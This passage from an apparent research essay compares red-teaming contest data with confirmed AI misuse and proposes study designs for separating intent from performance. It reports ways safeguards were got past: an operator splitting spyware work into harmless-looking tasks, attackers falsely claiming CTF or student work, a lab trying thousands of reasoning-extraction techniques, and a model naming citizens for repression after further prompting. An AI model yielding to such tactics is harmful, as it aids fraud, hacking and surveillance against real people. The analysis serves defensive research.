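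The accuracy also gives a minimum for how far apart the collections are. If *a* is the classifier's true accuracy and *d* is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, then

*d* ≥ 2*a* − 1.

An accuracy of 90% would mean a distance of at least 0.8.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports a similar test on 18 datasets, some of attacks and some of harmless text. A classifier that read a language model's internal activity identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Always guessing the largest dataset would have been right about 14% of the time, so each dataset evidently has a distinctive style.

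A high score on such a test doesn't show what the difference is. The classifier may be relying on the layout of an email, typing errors made on phones, or a phrase that contestants copied from the briefing. A score of 50% wouldn't show that two groups of people wanted the same thing, either, since a contestant and a criminal can type identical words. The test can show that contest prompts are a poor sample of some other kind of text, which is reason enough for a developer to be cautious about training on them.

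Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two widely used safety test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. On two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the real queries. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that both test sets rely heavily on overtly alarming wording, though researchers put the sets together, not crowds at an event.

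Kaur adds that a test set can be far from ordinary use and still close to real attacks, which is what its designers want. Determining whether it is close would require a large public collection of real attack traffic, and Kaur knows of none. This lack of data also limits any comparison between event transcripts and misuse.

### Detectors on unfamiliar prompts

Differences in style would matter less if detectors worked equally well across styles, but an early test was discouraging. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a mixture of human judgement and automatic filtering to label 10,166 user queries from the Vicuna demonstration in spring 2023. It classed 7.10% as toxic and 1.75% as jailbreaks. OpenAI's moderation tool at the time caught only 11.7% of the toxic queries in the test. A detector called HateBERT caught 77.3%, but about 94% of what it flagged was harmless.

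The researchers then trained the same small language model on different datasets and tested each version on the real queries. The version trained on a combination of six older toxicity datasets caught 37.2% of the toxic queries and 5.1% of the jailbreaks. The version trained on other queries from the Vicuna demonstration caught 68.7% of the toxic queries and 83.5% of the jailbreaks. Much of the older data came from social media, where people state their views outright, whereas chatbot users ask questions and give instructions. ToxicChat shows that detectors trained on one kind of text work badly on another, but it didn't test detectors trained on data from red-teaming events.

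*CourtGuard* (2026), which judged conversations by the harm in the chatbot's reply, disagreed with many of ToxicChat's labels, partly because some replies were missing and partly because the chatbot had refused some jailbreaks. When a chatbot refuses a jailbreak, its reply is harmless, but the request may still have been malicious. Developers therefore need labels for requests if they want to detect intent, and for replies if they want to measure danger.

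Fomin's study is more recent and includes attacks from public challenges. Researchers usually test a detector on new prompts from the same datasets they used to train it. Fomin instead left out one whole dataset at a time, trained the detector on the others and tested it on the missing one. The study measured AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. For detectors using activations from Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell from 0.996 under the usual method to 0.912 with whole datasets left out. This means the number of such pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 4 to 88 per 1,000. Across four models, the drop in AUC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

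Some individual results were worse. The detector caught 99.5% of attacks from Mosscap, a game in which players try to get a password out of a model, after training on other Mosscap prompts, but 79.4% without that training. It caught 71.4% of the attacks from an email-based prompt-injection challenge and 42.8% of the prompts in HarmBench. It also wrongly flagged 17.4% of ordinary business emails from the Enron archive when it hadn't trained on similar emails, up from 0.8% when it had.

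Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector could do well by recognising the dataset rather than the attack. This can't be the whole explanation, because detectors also did worse on most of the datasets that mixed the two. Fomin found features that seemed to be such shortcuts, but removing them hardly changed the results, and seven standard remedies didn't close the gap.

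The drop is consistent with what Kaushik and colleagues found when they trained models on questions written to fool another model. The drop gives developers good reason to doubt a detector tested only on prompts from the contest that supplied its training data. Its size for real criminals is unknown, since Fomin's attack datasets come from researchers, games and challenges. It could be smaller if criminals mostly copy published jailbreaks, as many WildChat users did.

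### When attacks are rare

Even a detector that transferred perfectly would perform very differently on a public chatbot than at a contest, because the share of prompts that are attacks is so different. Let *p* be that share, *s* the share of attacks that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly flags. The probability that a flagged prompt is really an attack is

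*sp* / [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)].

Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless prompts. At a contest where 80% of prompts are attacks, 1,000 prompts would include 800 attacks and 200 harmless prompts. The detector would flag 760 of the attacks and 4 of the harmless prompts, so 760 of its 764 flags, or 99.5%, would be correct.

If the same detector is used on a chatbot where 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a million prompts will include 100 attacks, and it will catch 95 of them. It will also flag about 20,000 of the 999,900 harmless prompts, so only about 0.5% of its flags will be correct. Its error rates are unchanged, but someone who acted on its flags would accuse roughly 210 innocent people for every attacker, if each prompt came from a different person. For even half its flags to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 harmless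 prompt in 10,500.

Existing detectors fall far short of that. In Fomin's tests, Meta's detector PromptGuard 2 caught 48.5% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts, the lowest rate among the main systems compared. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were a jailbreak, about 1.2% of the prompts it flagged would be jailbreaks. The Grok study seems to have had a milder version of this problem. An AI model flagged 2,643 image conversations as abusive, but Fontana and colleagues settled on about 1,500 after human annotation.

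Companies can reduce false alarms by looking at accounts instead of single prompts. Suppose 1 account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and the hypothetical detector checks three prompts from each account. It flags 95% of attackers' prompts and 2% of harmless ones, so an attacker's prompt is 47.5 times as likely to be flagged. If errors were independent, three flags would multiply the odds that an account belongs to an attacker by 47.5³, or about 107,000, raising the probability to about 91%. But errors are rarely independent. A crime novelist, or a nurse who often asks about overdoses, will set off the detector for the same reason every time, so three flags from one account may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

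All these calculations count a flag as correct if the writer had an elicitation goal. At the contest, 99.5% of flags are correct in that sense, but quite possibly none of them identifies someone who intends misuse. On the public chatbot, some of the 95 detected attacks will come from people who are bored, curious or want an erotic story. The share of the chatbot's flags that identify someone who wants to do harm is therefore lower than 0.5%, and the text of the prompts can't show how much lower.

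## Case reports of confirmed AI misuse

Investigators at an AI company can sometimes find out what a user wanted by looking beyond the prompt. They can link accounts that seem unrelated, match a model's output to posts on social media, and share information with other companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish some of what they find. Their case reports are stronger evidence of intent to misuse AI than chat logs are, because they often identify a victim, a customer or a stolen database.

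"Confirmed" means different things in different cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of biological research that could also help someone make a weapon, but Anthropic does not assert that the scientists meant any harm. The company banned some of them for using Claude from countries where it doesn't offer it. The evidence of a harmful aim is much stronger in the cases of fraud, propaganda, hacking and state surveillance.

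### Fraud and propaganda

An app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at people in the United States. It advertised the service as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles in a user's feed were fake personas run by Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas exchanging about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. Users paid to keep chatting. The studio also hired real people to appear on video calls, which reassured users who had doubts, and another company's model suggested what these workers should type. Anthropic (2025) had already described a romance scam bot that used much the same methods on a far smaller scale.

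The studio didn't need a jailbreak. Its standing instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. Anthropic writes that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange", which may be slightly too strong. The instructions told the personas never to disclose that they were automated, and in a few exchanges the model's reasoning mentioned the harm before the model continued. But the people typing to Claude were the victims, so a detector that judged users by their messages would have had little chance of catching the studio.

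In Kenya, one operator asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 posts that praised a minister for stopping an electricity price rise or claimed that the opposition was breaking apart. The posts had to look like spontaneous public comments. The operator used the same template, word for word, to advertise shops, so the requests looked like marketing. The political posts became an influence operation mainly because fake accounts were going to publish them. The operator had already decided what to say and wanted Claude to supply volume and a natural style. Anthropic mentions no refusals and found no sign that the posts had reached real people.

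In both cases the model did one job in a larger operation, which seems to be common. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to make its existing work more efficient. The February 2026 update adds that such groups combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different companies' models at different stages. When they do, each company sees only part of the operation.

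Some propagandists make less effort to hide what they are doing. An operator in Bangladesh, who rotated through 29 Claude accounts, used a program named "fake_news_3.py" to make up stories for rural supporters of one political party. The file name is strong evidence that the operator meant to deceive, even without tracing where the stories went.

### Hacking and state surveillance

ShinyHunters is a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. Suspected affiliates used Claude through much of this process. One of them searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. The hackers took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. They often gave Claude a general goal, such as making use of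 a stolen login, and let it write and run programs until it succeeded.

The hackers also stole a victim's API key, a credential that lets software access a paid AI service, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. The traffic would have appeared in the logs under the legitimate owner's name.

Anthropic mentions no refusals in the ShinyHunters case, but safeguards hindered an Iranian operator who was building spyware and fake login pages to use against people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the operator's openly malicious requests. The operator got further by splitting the work into web-development tasks that each looked harmless and spreading them over smaller sessions.

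A police academy student in China asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Claude refused, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten real private citizens and sorted them into groups for treatment such as coercive questioning or close monitoring. A transcript from a red-teaming contest could show the same sequence of refusal, rewording and success without involving real targets.

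### Real operations beside event attacks

The table compares these cases with a typical contest attack. Its entries for how visible the harm is and how ordinary the requests look are rough judgements, because Anthropic publishes few of the prompts.

| Case | Harm visible in one request? | What the requests looked like | Duration | Real target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating apps | Rarely | Companion role play | At least two weeks | At least 25,000 users |
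| Kenyan posts | Partly | Marketing copy | Several sessions | The Kenyan public |
| Data theft and extortion | Depends on the step | General technical goals | Hours for some break-ins, weeks on one stolen key | Companies and their customers |
| Iranian spyware | Rarely, once divided up | Web development | Several sessions | People in Iran |
| List of citizens | Yes | A government report | A refusal, then further prompting | Ten named people |
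| Typical contest attack | Usually | Anything from blunt demands to ordinary conversation | Thirty minutes to several weeks | Invented, or none |

Contest rules help explain the difference in visibility. A judge has to recognise a violation in the transcript, so contestants have little reason to attempt harm that depends on what someone later does with the output. Fifty cheerful posts about electricity prices would earn no points in most contests, and neither would the requests of a Russian procurement manager who used Claude to get European-made goods around trade controls. Anthropic found his case hard to detect because each price enquiry and supplier search seemed mundane.

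Google's May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* similarly reports that malicious hackers' most common use of language models "mirrors that of standard users", namely research and troubleshooting. Some real misuse looks out of the ordinary, including the list of ten citizens and the requests to Grok for sexualised pictures of real women. The organisers of DEF CON 31 also found that attacks at red-teaming events don't always look sinister.

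Time spent does not clearly distinguish confirmed misuse from red-teaming contests. *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* (Mitchell, 2026) describes hackers who planned, built and ran a campaign to steal login details in under six hours, and many contestants spend longer. How people use the time is more revealing. A contestant can stop once the judge accepts an answer. But a weapons team in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software test-fired a rocket and, when the test apparently failed, came back to Claude within hours to ask why.

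A real target probably makes the most difference, because it gives people reasons to request things that no contest judge would reward. One hacker in Google's May 2026 report tried to find out the exact make and model of a particular person's computer, and asked for photographs of that person using it. A contestant attacking an invented company would gain nothing from such details. Still, a name in a prompt is weak evidence of a real target, because contest scenarios also contain names and a model may be unable to distinguish real ones from invented ones.

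The cases only partly support the expectation that criminals hide more than contestants do. Many operators disguised their location or spread their work over several accounts. But three Iranian propaganda teams registered with foreign phone numbers and repeatedly told Claude which institutions they worked for. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a group of Iranian state hackers that asked for help with a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key. These details helped Google disrupt the group's campaign. Careless people are easier to catch, though, so published cases may make misusers look more careless than they are.

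The person behind an operation may also be writing fewer of the prompts. The November 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that attackers are increasingly moving from basic prompting to frameworks in which several AI agents work autonomously. In these frameworks, software writes many of the prompts. Many older red-teaming events collected transcripts of a person arguing with a chatbot, which resemble only a small part of this misuse.

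### Attackers who pose as contestants

Some real attackers claim to be in hacking competitions, the kind of event whose records researchers use to study attackers. Google describes a hacker linked to China who asked its model Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the hacker had already broken into. When Gemini declined, the hacker claimed to be in a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, a competition in which people practise breaking into systems, and got useful information. After that, the hacker began many requests with phrases such as "I am working on a CTF problem". The Iranian group with the revealing script claimed to be working on a student project or writing a paper. A third group, in Google's May 2026 report, told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor.

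Google points out that the same prompts from a real contestant would be harmless. A cover story therefore makes intent harder to read in both directions. If a developer treats talk of a contest as a sign of innocence, attackers will use it to get help. If the developer treats it as a sign of guilt, genuine students and contestants will come under suspicion. How much the claim should count depends on who makes it:

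odds of misuse after the claim = odds before × P(claim | misuse) / P(claim | no misuse).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 people who ask how to exploit a software flaw intends misuse, and that 20% of the honest ones say they are asking for a contest. If only 5% of attackers say this, the claim lowers the chance of misuse to about 1 in 4,000, and a developer has good reason to be more helpful to people who make it. But that gives attackers good reason to make the claim too, and if 60% of them do, the chance rises to about 3 in 1,000. People who make the claim are then more likely than the average asker to intend misuse, although about 997 in 1,000 of them are still telling the truth.

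One of the extortionists in the ShinyHunters case claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. The extortionist also seems to have searched other people's bounty reports for information about targets. The bounties were apparently for ordinary software flaws, and the evidence for them is the extortionist's own claim. If the claim is true, someone who intends misuse can submit a valid report under a programme's rules, and the report itself wouldn't reveal that intent.

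Bounty archives can also help attackers. Google saw hackers experimenting with an add-on for AI coding tools that draws on more than 85,000 flaws that a Chinese bounty platform collected between 2010 and 2016. The people who first reported those flaws may have had no harmful purpose.

The case most similar to a red-teaming contest involves a Chinese AI laboratory that wanted to train its own model to imitate the private reasoning Claude produces before answering. The laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to get it to reveal this reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, and the laboratory used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. A log of these requests might look like a contest archive. The harm was mainly commercial, and the account comes from Anthropic, which was also the injured party.

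### What companies find and publish

Nahema Marchal and colleagues made an early count of misuse by tactic in *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), using about 200 publicly reported incidents from January 2023 to March 2024. Most incidents used easily available AI features and took little technical skill. The most common tactics involved imitating a real person or fabricating evidence. The incidents came largely from news coverage, so the count favours misuse that somebody noticed and a journalist found interesting. For example, it is more likely to include a fake video of a politician than a fraudster's use of AI to correct spelling.

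Newer counts come from the companies' own records, but the most detailed one covers only hacking. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use of AI was for offensive tooling such as malware, which involved 67.3% of the accounts, or about 560, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Marchal and colleagues counted incidents of many kinds, whereas Anthropic included only accounts banned for hacking, so the difference between their results doesn't show that misuse has shifted from fakery to hacking since 2024.

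Even within hacking, the 67.3% is a share of the people Anthropic caught through automated safeguards and its investigators' work. Requests for malware are presumably easier to detect than requests to summarise a company's staff directory, so the true share of hackers who use AI to write malware could be a good deal lower.

The cases companies find also depend on what they search for and what others report to them. Anthropic began its Kenyan investigation after a tip from OpenAI, and it found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from an outside research project. In biology, it searched 30 days of activity connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search like that can't find someone acting alone with no connection to those institutions.

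Other misuse continues where the AI company can't see it. One platform for biologists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a national surveillance system, but the finished system runs on models inside the country, so banning his account didn't shut it down. Anthropic also can't follow propaganda after it is published and has to rely on outside research to learn what happened to it. That research can strengthen a case considerably, as when investigators found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's output exactly.

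Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Four of the eight case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are about covert influence operations, but this doesn't mean that such operations make up half of all ChatGPT misuse. Companies also have interests that may affect which cases they publish, though this doesn't make the cases false. Google sells threat intelligence, and Anthropic uses its biology cases to argue for restricting the most capable models to users it has vetted.

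These filters can reverse the apparent order of two kinds of misuse. If *N* is the number of operations of some kind, *d* the chance that a company detects one and *b* the chance that it publishes a case it has detected, the expected number of published cases is

*N* × *d* × *b*.

Suppose there are 1,000 small frauds and 100 serious intrusions. A company detects 1% of the frauds and publishes 10% of those it detects, while it detects 20% of the intrusions and publishes half of those. On average, it will publish one fraud and ten intrusions, although fraud is ten times as common. These numbers are invented, and companies don't publish their real detection and publication rates. They may not even know their detection rates, since that would require knowing how many operations they missed.

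## Study designs that can separate performance from intent

Comparing event archives with company case reports shows only the total gap between them. Separating that gap into a staging effect and a selection effect requires studies designed to do so. Psychologists developed some of these designs in the 1960s, and several would be easy to add to an event.

### Asking, predicting and pretending

Research on lie detectors shows how such a study can work. In a 1952 experiment, students became harder to catch lying once they heard that the machine had caught them. Police interrogators believed that this knowledge made suspects easier to catch, and went to great lengths to show them that the machine worked. Orne (1969), in *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*, attributes the difference to what the students wanted. In interviews, many said they thought only habitual liars could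 beat the machine, so, unlike suspects, they hoped it would catch them.

Orne and a colleague then told some students that highly intelligent, emotionally stable people could fool the lie detector. Among these students, those who were told they had failed to fool it reacted more strongly on the next trial than those who were told they had succeeded. The stronger reactions made them easier to catch, as the interrogators would have expected. Interviews had shown that motives differed between the laboratory and the police station, and this experiment confirmed that the difference affected detection.

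Orne called such interviews, and two related techniques, quasi-controls. People in a quasi-control help the researcher find out how the study looks to participants, whereas an ordinary control group goes through the study without the treatment.

An event organiser could start by having someone who didn't run the event interview contestants when they finish. The interviewer would ask what they thought the organisers hoped to see, what they thought other people were trying, and what sort of attack would have made them look good. Orne warned that people may work out a study's purpose only near the end, or even during the interview, so their answers may not describe what they believed at the start. His remedy was to stop separate groups at different points and question them then. A contest organiser could pull out 20 randomly chosen people after half an hour, interview them and pay them in full.

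In a pilot evaluation, NIST (2025) gave red-teamers a questionnaire about how many attacks they tried, how much effort these took and whether they changed strategy. It didn't include a question about what they thought NIST wanted, though one could be added. Interviewers should tell people beforehand that their answers won't affect their prizes, and what, if anything, the interviewer would have to report to the police.

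Orne's next technique was the "non-experiment". The organiser recruits people from the same pool as the contestants, shows them the instructions, scoring rules and chat window, and asks them to write the prompts they would submit, without ever connecting them to a model. Suppose that 40% of their prompts are about weapons, 35% about hate and 25% about fraud, while the real contestants' shares are 45%, 35% and 20%. The total variation distance between the two mixes is

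½ (|45 − 40| + |35 − 35| + |20 − 25|) = 5 percentage points,

so only one prompt in 20 would have to change topic for the mixes to match. This would show that people could have guessed the topics from the briefing alone. It wouldn't show that guessing is what the contestants did, and Orne was careful about this. A large distance would be more informative, because something other than the briefing, such as the model's replies, must then have influenced the choice of topics. The technique needs no deception and exposes nobody to harmful output, although some people may find the prompts unpleasant to write.

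Orne's third quasi-control was a group of pretenders, like the people who pretended to be hypnotized in his snake and acid experiment. Contestants already pretend to be criminals, but an event lacks real criminals to compare them with. An AI company could supply transcripts from confirmed misusers. It would give people with no criminal purpose the same aim and starting position as one of these misusers, such as a fraudster who needs emails that will fool a bank's customers. It would then mix their transcripts with the fraudster's and ask analysts to sort them blind. The pretenders would have to work without seeing the case file, because Orne's pretenders knew only what the hypnotized participants knew.

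If the analysts did better than chance, whatever they relied on would be a possible sign of real misuse. If they didn't, they would have failed to recognise intent from the text, even though the fraudster certainly had it. The company would have to replace victims' details in the real transcripts with bland placeholders and put similar ones in the pretenders' transcripts, or the analysts could tell them apart by the missing details. It would also need to keep the pretenders' emails from leaving the test system, because some would deceive real people.

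*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) also uses paid testers as stand-ins for criminals, but to measure ability. A developer would first have to establish that the testers are better at evading safeguards than novice misusers, have at least the same resources and information, earn large sums for successes that match the threat, and have no other incentive. Experts must also adjust for illegal methods that testers can't use. If all this holds and the testers fail, novices would probably fail too. The testers' results don't show how many novices want to try.

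### Putting limits on the organiser's influence

Interviews can suggest that contestants were trying to please the organiser, but they can't show how much difference this made. The method that de Quidt and colleagues used on economic tasks can put limits on it. Suppose an event lets people choose which harm to pursue, and the organiser randomly divides them into three groups. These results are invented:

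| What the group hears | Share who choose fraud |
|---|---|
| The organisers hope to see fraud requests | 60% |
| Nothing about fraud | 35% |
| The organisers hope not to see fraud requests | 25% |

Let *a* be the share who would choose fraud if contestants didn't care what the organisers hoped for. The method gives

25% ≤ *a* ≤ 60%.

The middle group's 35% may already reflect some wish to please. Within these limits, the true figure is between 25% and 60%. With 200 people in each group, allowing for chance at both ends widens that range to roughly 19% to 67%.

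The range holds only if the messages influence contestants more than any hint about fraud already in the event. That is plausible where the briefing gives little guidance on which harm to choose. But if its only worked example is a phishing email, contestants in all three groups may think the organisers want fraud, and *a* could be below 25%.

The other danger is contestants who enjoy defying organisers. De Quidt and colleagues checked for defiance by having people do a task twice, the second time with a message asking them to do either more or less. About 65% changed their behaviour as asked, 30% didn't change and 5% did the opposite. The participants were online workers, who may well be more obliging than people at a hacker convention, so an organiser should repeat the check with contestants.

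The messages also raise an honesty problem because the same organisers can't sincerely hope both to see fraud requests and not to see them. De Quidt and colleagues' weaker wording avoids this by stating an expectation instead of a hope. An organiser could write, "We expect people who read this message to choose fraud more often than they otherwise would," and tell the other group that they expect its readers to choose fraud less often. Both statements are true if the messages work. Lying would be bad for the method as well as for the participants, because people used to organisers' tricks will ignore the message.

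Even a narrow range would describe only contestants. Everyone in the three groups answered the same invitation, knew the event was a test and could win the same prizes. The method limits only one part of the staging effect, the wish to give organisers what they want. It can't reduce the selection effect, because fraudsters who didn't attend aren't in any of the groups.

### Reweighting the topics

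Analysts sometimes try to correct for an unrealistic mix of topics after an event. Suppose half of the prompts at an event ask for hate speech and half for help with fraud, and the attacks succeed 20% and 40% of the time. The overall success rate is 30%. If 10% of the harmful requests in a company's traffic are for hate speech and 90% are for fraud, an analyst can recalculate the rate with those shares:

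(0.10 × 20%) + (0.90 × 40%) = 38%.

This is the same as counting each hate prompt as 0.2 of a prompt (0.10/0.50) and each fraud prompt as 1.8 prompts (0.90/0.50). Reweighting makes the average less precise. With 1,000 independent prompts from the event, the reweighted average is about as precise as an average of 610 equally weighted prompts. The traffic shares are also uncertain, because harmful requests are rare in ordinary use and most of what a detector flags may be harmless.

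Reweighting can't restore a category that the event left out. Suppose 20% of harmful requests in the traffic are for help with stalking, 8% are for hate speech and 72% are for fraud, but the event had no stalking prompts. The weight for stalking would be 0.20 divided by zero, which is undefined. Hate speech and fraud contribute 30.4 percentage points to the overall success rate, and stalking contributes between 0 and 20. The overall rate could therefore be anything from 30.4% to 50.4%, and more data on hate speech and fraud wouldn't narrow that range.

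The 38% estimate also depends on the assumption that contestants' fraud requests succeed as often as real fraudsters' requests. Contestants may ask bluntly for a scam, while real fraudsters ask for what looks like marketing copy. If the fraudsters' requests succeeded 90% of the time, the overall rate would be 83%. Finer categories can help, for instance by separating blunt requests from disguised ones, but each category needs enough prompts from the event.

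Reweighting an event's prompts to match the topics of real traffic doesn't reveal intent. For example, 90% of the prompts may be about fraud after reweighting, but only because the analyst chose weights that produce that share. If nobody at the event intended misuse, the share of prompts written with that intent is zero under any weights, even weights that match real traffic perfectly in topic, length and language.

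### The same person at an event and at home

The most direct way to measure the staging effect is to compare what contestants type at an event with what they type in their own accounts. Selection can't explain the difference, because the same people are being compared in both settings. But the result may not hold for all contestants, since those who agree to share their chats may be more law-abiding than those who refuse.

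Researchers should ask for conversations that contestants had with AI models before hearing about the study. Comparing these with conversations from after the event could show whether contestants keep habits they picked up there. These records would not include conversations on a second account or with a model that someone runs on their own computer.

Harmful requests may also be too rare to count. The people who donated their chats to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had about 162 conversations each. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is an attempt at misuse, 100 such donors would provide fewer than two attempts. The design could therefore show that contestants seldom make the kinds of requests at home that they make at an event, but measuring how seldom would require a very large study.

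Privacy is the main ethical difficulty. A person's chats may cover their health, their employer's secrets and the troubles of friends who never agreed to take part. Software on the donor's computer could count topics and send researchers only the totals, but then researchers couldn't check whether a "fraud" conversation came from a thief or from someone who had received a suspicious email. If researchers read the chats themselves, they might come across a planned crime. The consent form has to explain what they would do about it, which will put off some of the people whose chats would be most relevant.

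### Free choice and field testing

A simpler study would vary how much contestants can choose. An organiser could randomly assign people to three groups with the same model, time and pay. The first group would get a list of harms, the second could pick any harm, and the third would have no goal. Comparing the first two groups would show how far the list determines the topics. Comparing the second and third would show how much of the harmful content appears only because the organiser asked for it.

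NIST has tried something close to the condition with no goal. Its pilot included a "Free Play" session in which people used an application to learn about any topic they liked. The instructions suggested a hobby or something they were curious about, which probably steered people towards harmless subjects. Any organiser of a free session has to suggest something or leave participants unsure what to do, and participants will still know that someone is recording them. They may also bring real problems, so the organiser needs a plan for medical emergencies and private information as well as for attacks.

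Schwartz and colleagues want evaluators to run field tests that follow hundreds or thousands of people over days or weeks, with random assignment, blinding and protections for human research subjects. NIST's pilot is a small example. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications for testing in three scenarios: television, meals and travel.

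Each scenario had one set of instructions for red-teamers and another for field testers. In the television scenario, red-teamers tried to make the application reveal plot twists, which stood in for private or dangerous information. Field testers were asked to imagine that they wanted to learn about a series without spoilers. An organiser who randomly assigned people to the two sets of instructions could measure how much being asked to attack changes what they type, without exposing anyone to dangerous material. The result might not carry over to weapons or fraud, where people have stronger reasons to hold back.

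The pilot's example scores show why such comparisons need care. On a scale where 10 is the highest risk, one television application scored as riskier in field testing (4.29) than in red-teaming (3.55). This difference came from the testers' own answers, and the two groups had filled in different questionnaires. The annotators' ratings were slightly higher for red-teaming (3.75 against 3.58).

Field testing can correct an impression of ordinary users based only on contests. It is much less useful for finding criminals, because few people will plan a fraud in front of researchers who know who they are. Schwartz and colleagues also want scenarios to balance realism against participants' safety, and researchers must stop a realistic session before it harms anyone outside the study.

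### Decoy services

Researchers can set up a decoy, or honeypot, to observe people who never agreed to be studied. The decoy looks like an unprotected service and records whoever tries to use it. No organiser has told these visitors what to ask, so a decoy largely avoids the staging effect.

For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built a decoy that imitates Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own computers. Four copies ran for 84 days from late June 2026 and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79% of the interactions were only queries about which models or software version the service had. Most of the prompts were sums, greetings and requests to repeat a word, probably automated checks that a model was there. Among about 56,000 requests to use a model, only 19 prompts were toxic.

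That doesn't mean people who break into AI services rarely want harmful text. The decoy had no language model behind it and gave canned replies, so a visitor with a real question had little reason to stay. Visitors also tried 501 times to download models that someone had altered to stop them refusing, and a person with such a model doesn't need a jailbreak. The clearest signs of bad intent were actions outside the conversations, including attempts to install cryptocurrency-mining software and to read files that hold passwords.

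A decoy with different bait attracted different traffic. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that the security company Permiso deliberately leaked a key to its own Amazon cloud account, which gave access to real models. Within minutes, somebody was using the key to run a sex-chat service. In two days the service made more than 75,000 successful calls to the models. Almost all of them were sexual, and some of the role play involved child sexual abuse. The earlier decoy mostly drew arithmetic, so the traffic to either decoy alone is a poor guide to what attackers in general want.

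The person who steals access may not be the person who writes the prompts. In Permiso's case, the thief wanted free computing power to resell, and the prompts apparently came from paying customers who may not have known about the theft. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a similar trade. Between December 2025 and January 2026, decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions in a campaign that found exposed services, checked them and sold access to them.

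Decoys have their own selection effect. Some resellers check whether an account records prompts and avoid those that do, so Permiso's records probably overrepresent careless resellers. Elzer and colleagues also warn that uninvited traffic isn't necessarily malicious, since search engines and researchers also scan the internet. One toxic prompt in their data asked for a methamphetamine recipe, which is also a favourite test among hobbyists. Advertising a decoy as a fraud tool would attract more fraudsters, but the advertisement would tell visitors what to ask for, which would bring back the staging problem.

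Visitors to a decoy can't consent to the study without learning that it is a decoy. Researchers therefore need a strong reason for the deception, and should collect only the data the study requires. Elzer and colleagues replaced identifying details before releasing their data. Their decoy also couldn't help anyone commit a crime, whereas Permiso's supplied real model output for two days. Amazon objected that Permiso had ignored basic security practices and taken no action when Amazon told it about the exposed key. Permiso replied that the restrictions Amazon first placed on the key did nothing to stop the abuse. A compromise would be a decoy with a weak model that answers harmless questions and disconnects when a request turns dangerous, but researchers then wouldn't learn what the visitor would have asked next.

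### Permission to run the studies

Some of these designs involve sending harmful requests to a company's live model, which can breach its terms of use. Companies sometimes grant permission, but when Feffer and colleagues asked several to let them attack their closed models, none replied, so the researchers left those models out of their experiment. This skews the evidence towards models whose licences allow testing.

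Researchers have asked for a safe harbour, an advance promise that a company won't ban or sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow stated rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites a 2024 proposal for one by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, along with work on the legal risks such researchers face. A safe harbour would make it easier to study contestants on the ordinary version of a chatbot. But it would bind only the company that made it, and it couldn't excuse fraud against a third party, settle a privacy complaint from someone named in a donated chat, or replace participants' consent. The rules also have to be narrow enough that a criminal can't claim protection by describing an attack as research.

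### What an event should publish

Most organisers won't run all these studies, but they can publish enough for others to judge what their data show.

| What to publish | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Full instructions, examples and any advice organisers gave during the event | Look for cues that shaped the prompts |
| Where the organisers advertised, who could enter, and how many people applied, took part and left early | Judge who is missing |
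| Pay, prizes and scoring rules, with the time of any change | Compare behaviour before and after a change |
| Whether the organiser or the participant chose the harm, for every prompt | Avoid counting assigned topics as interests |
| Harms that the event excluded | See which gaps reweighting can't fill |
| Every attempt, including failures, with its time and an anonymous participant number | Tell one persistent person from many people |
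| The judging criteria and how often judges agreed | Recalculate success rates under another standard |
| The exact models and safeguards | Avoid applying the results to a different system |
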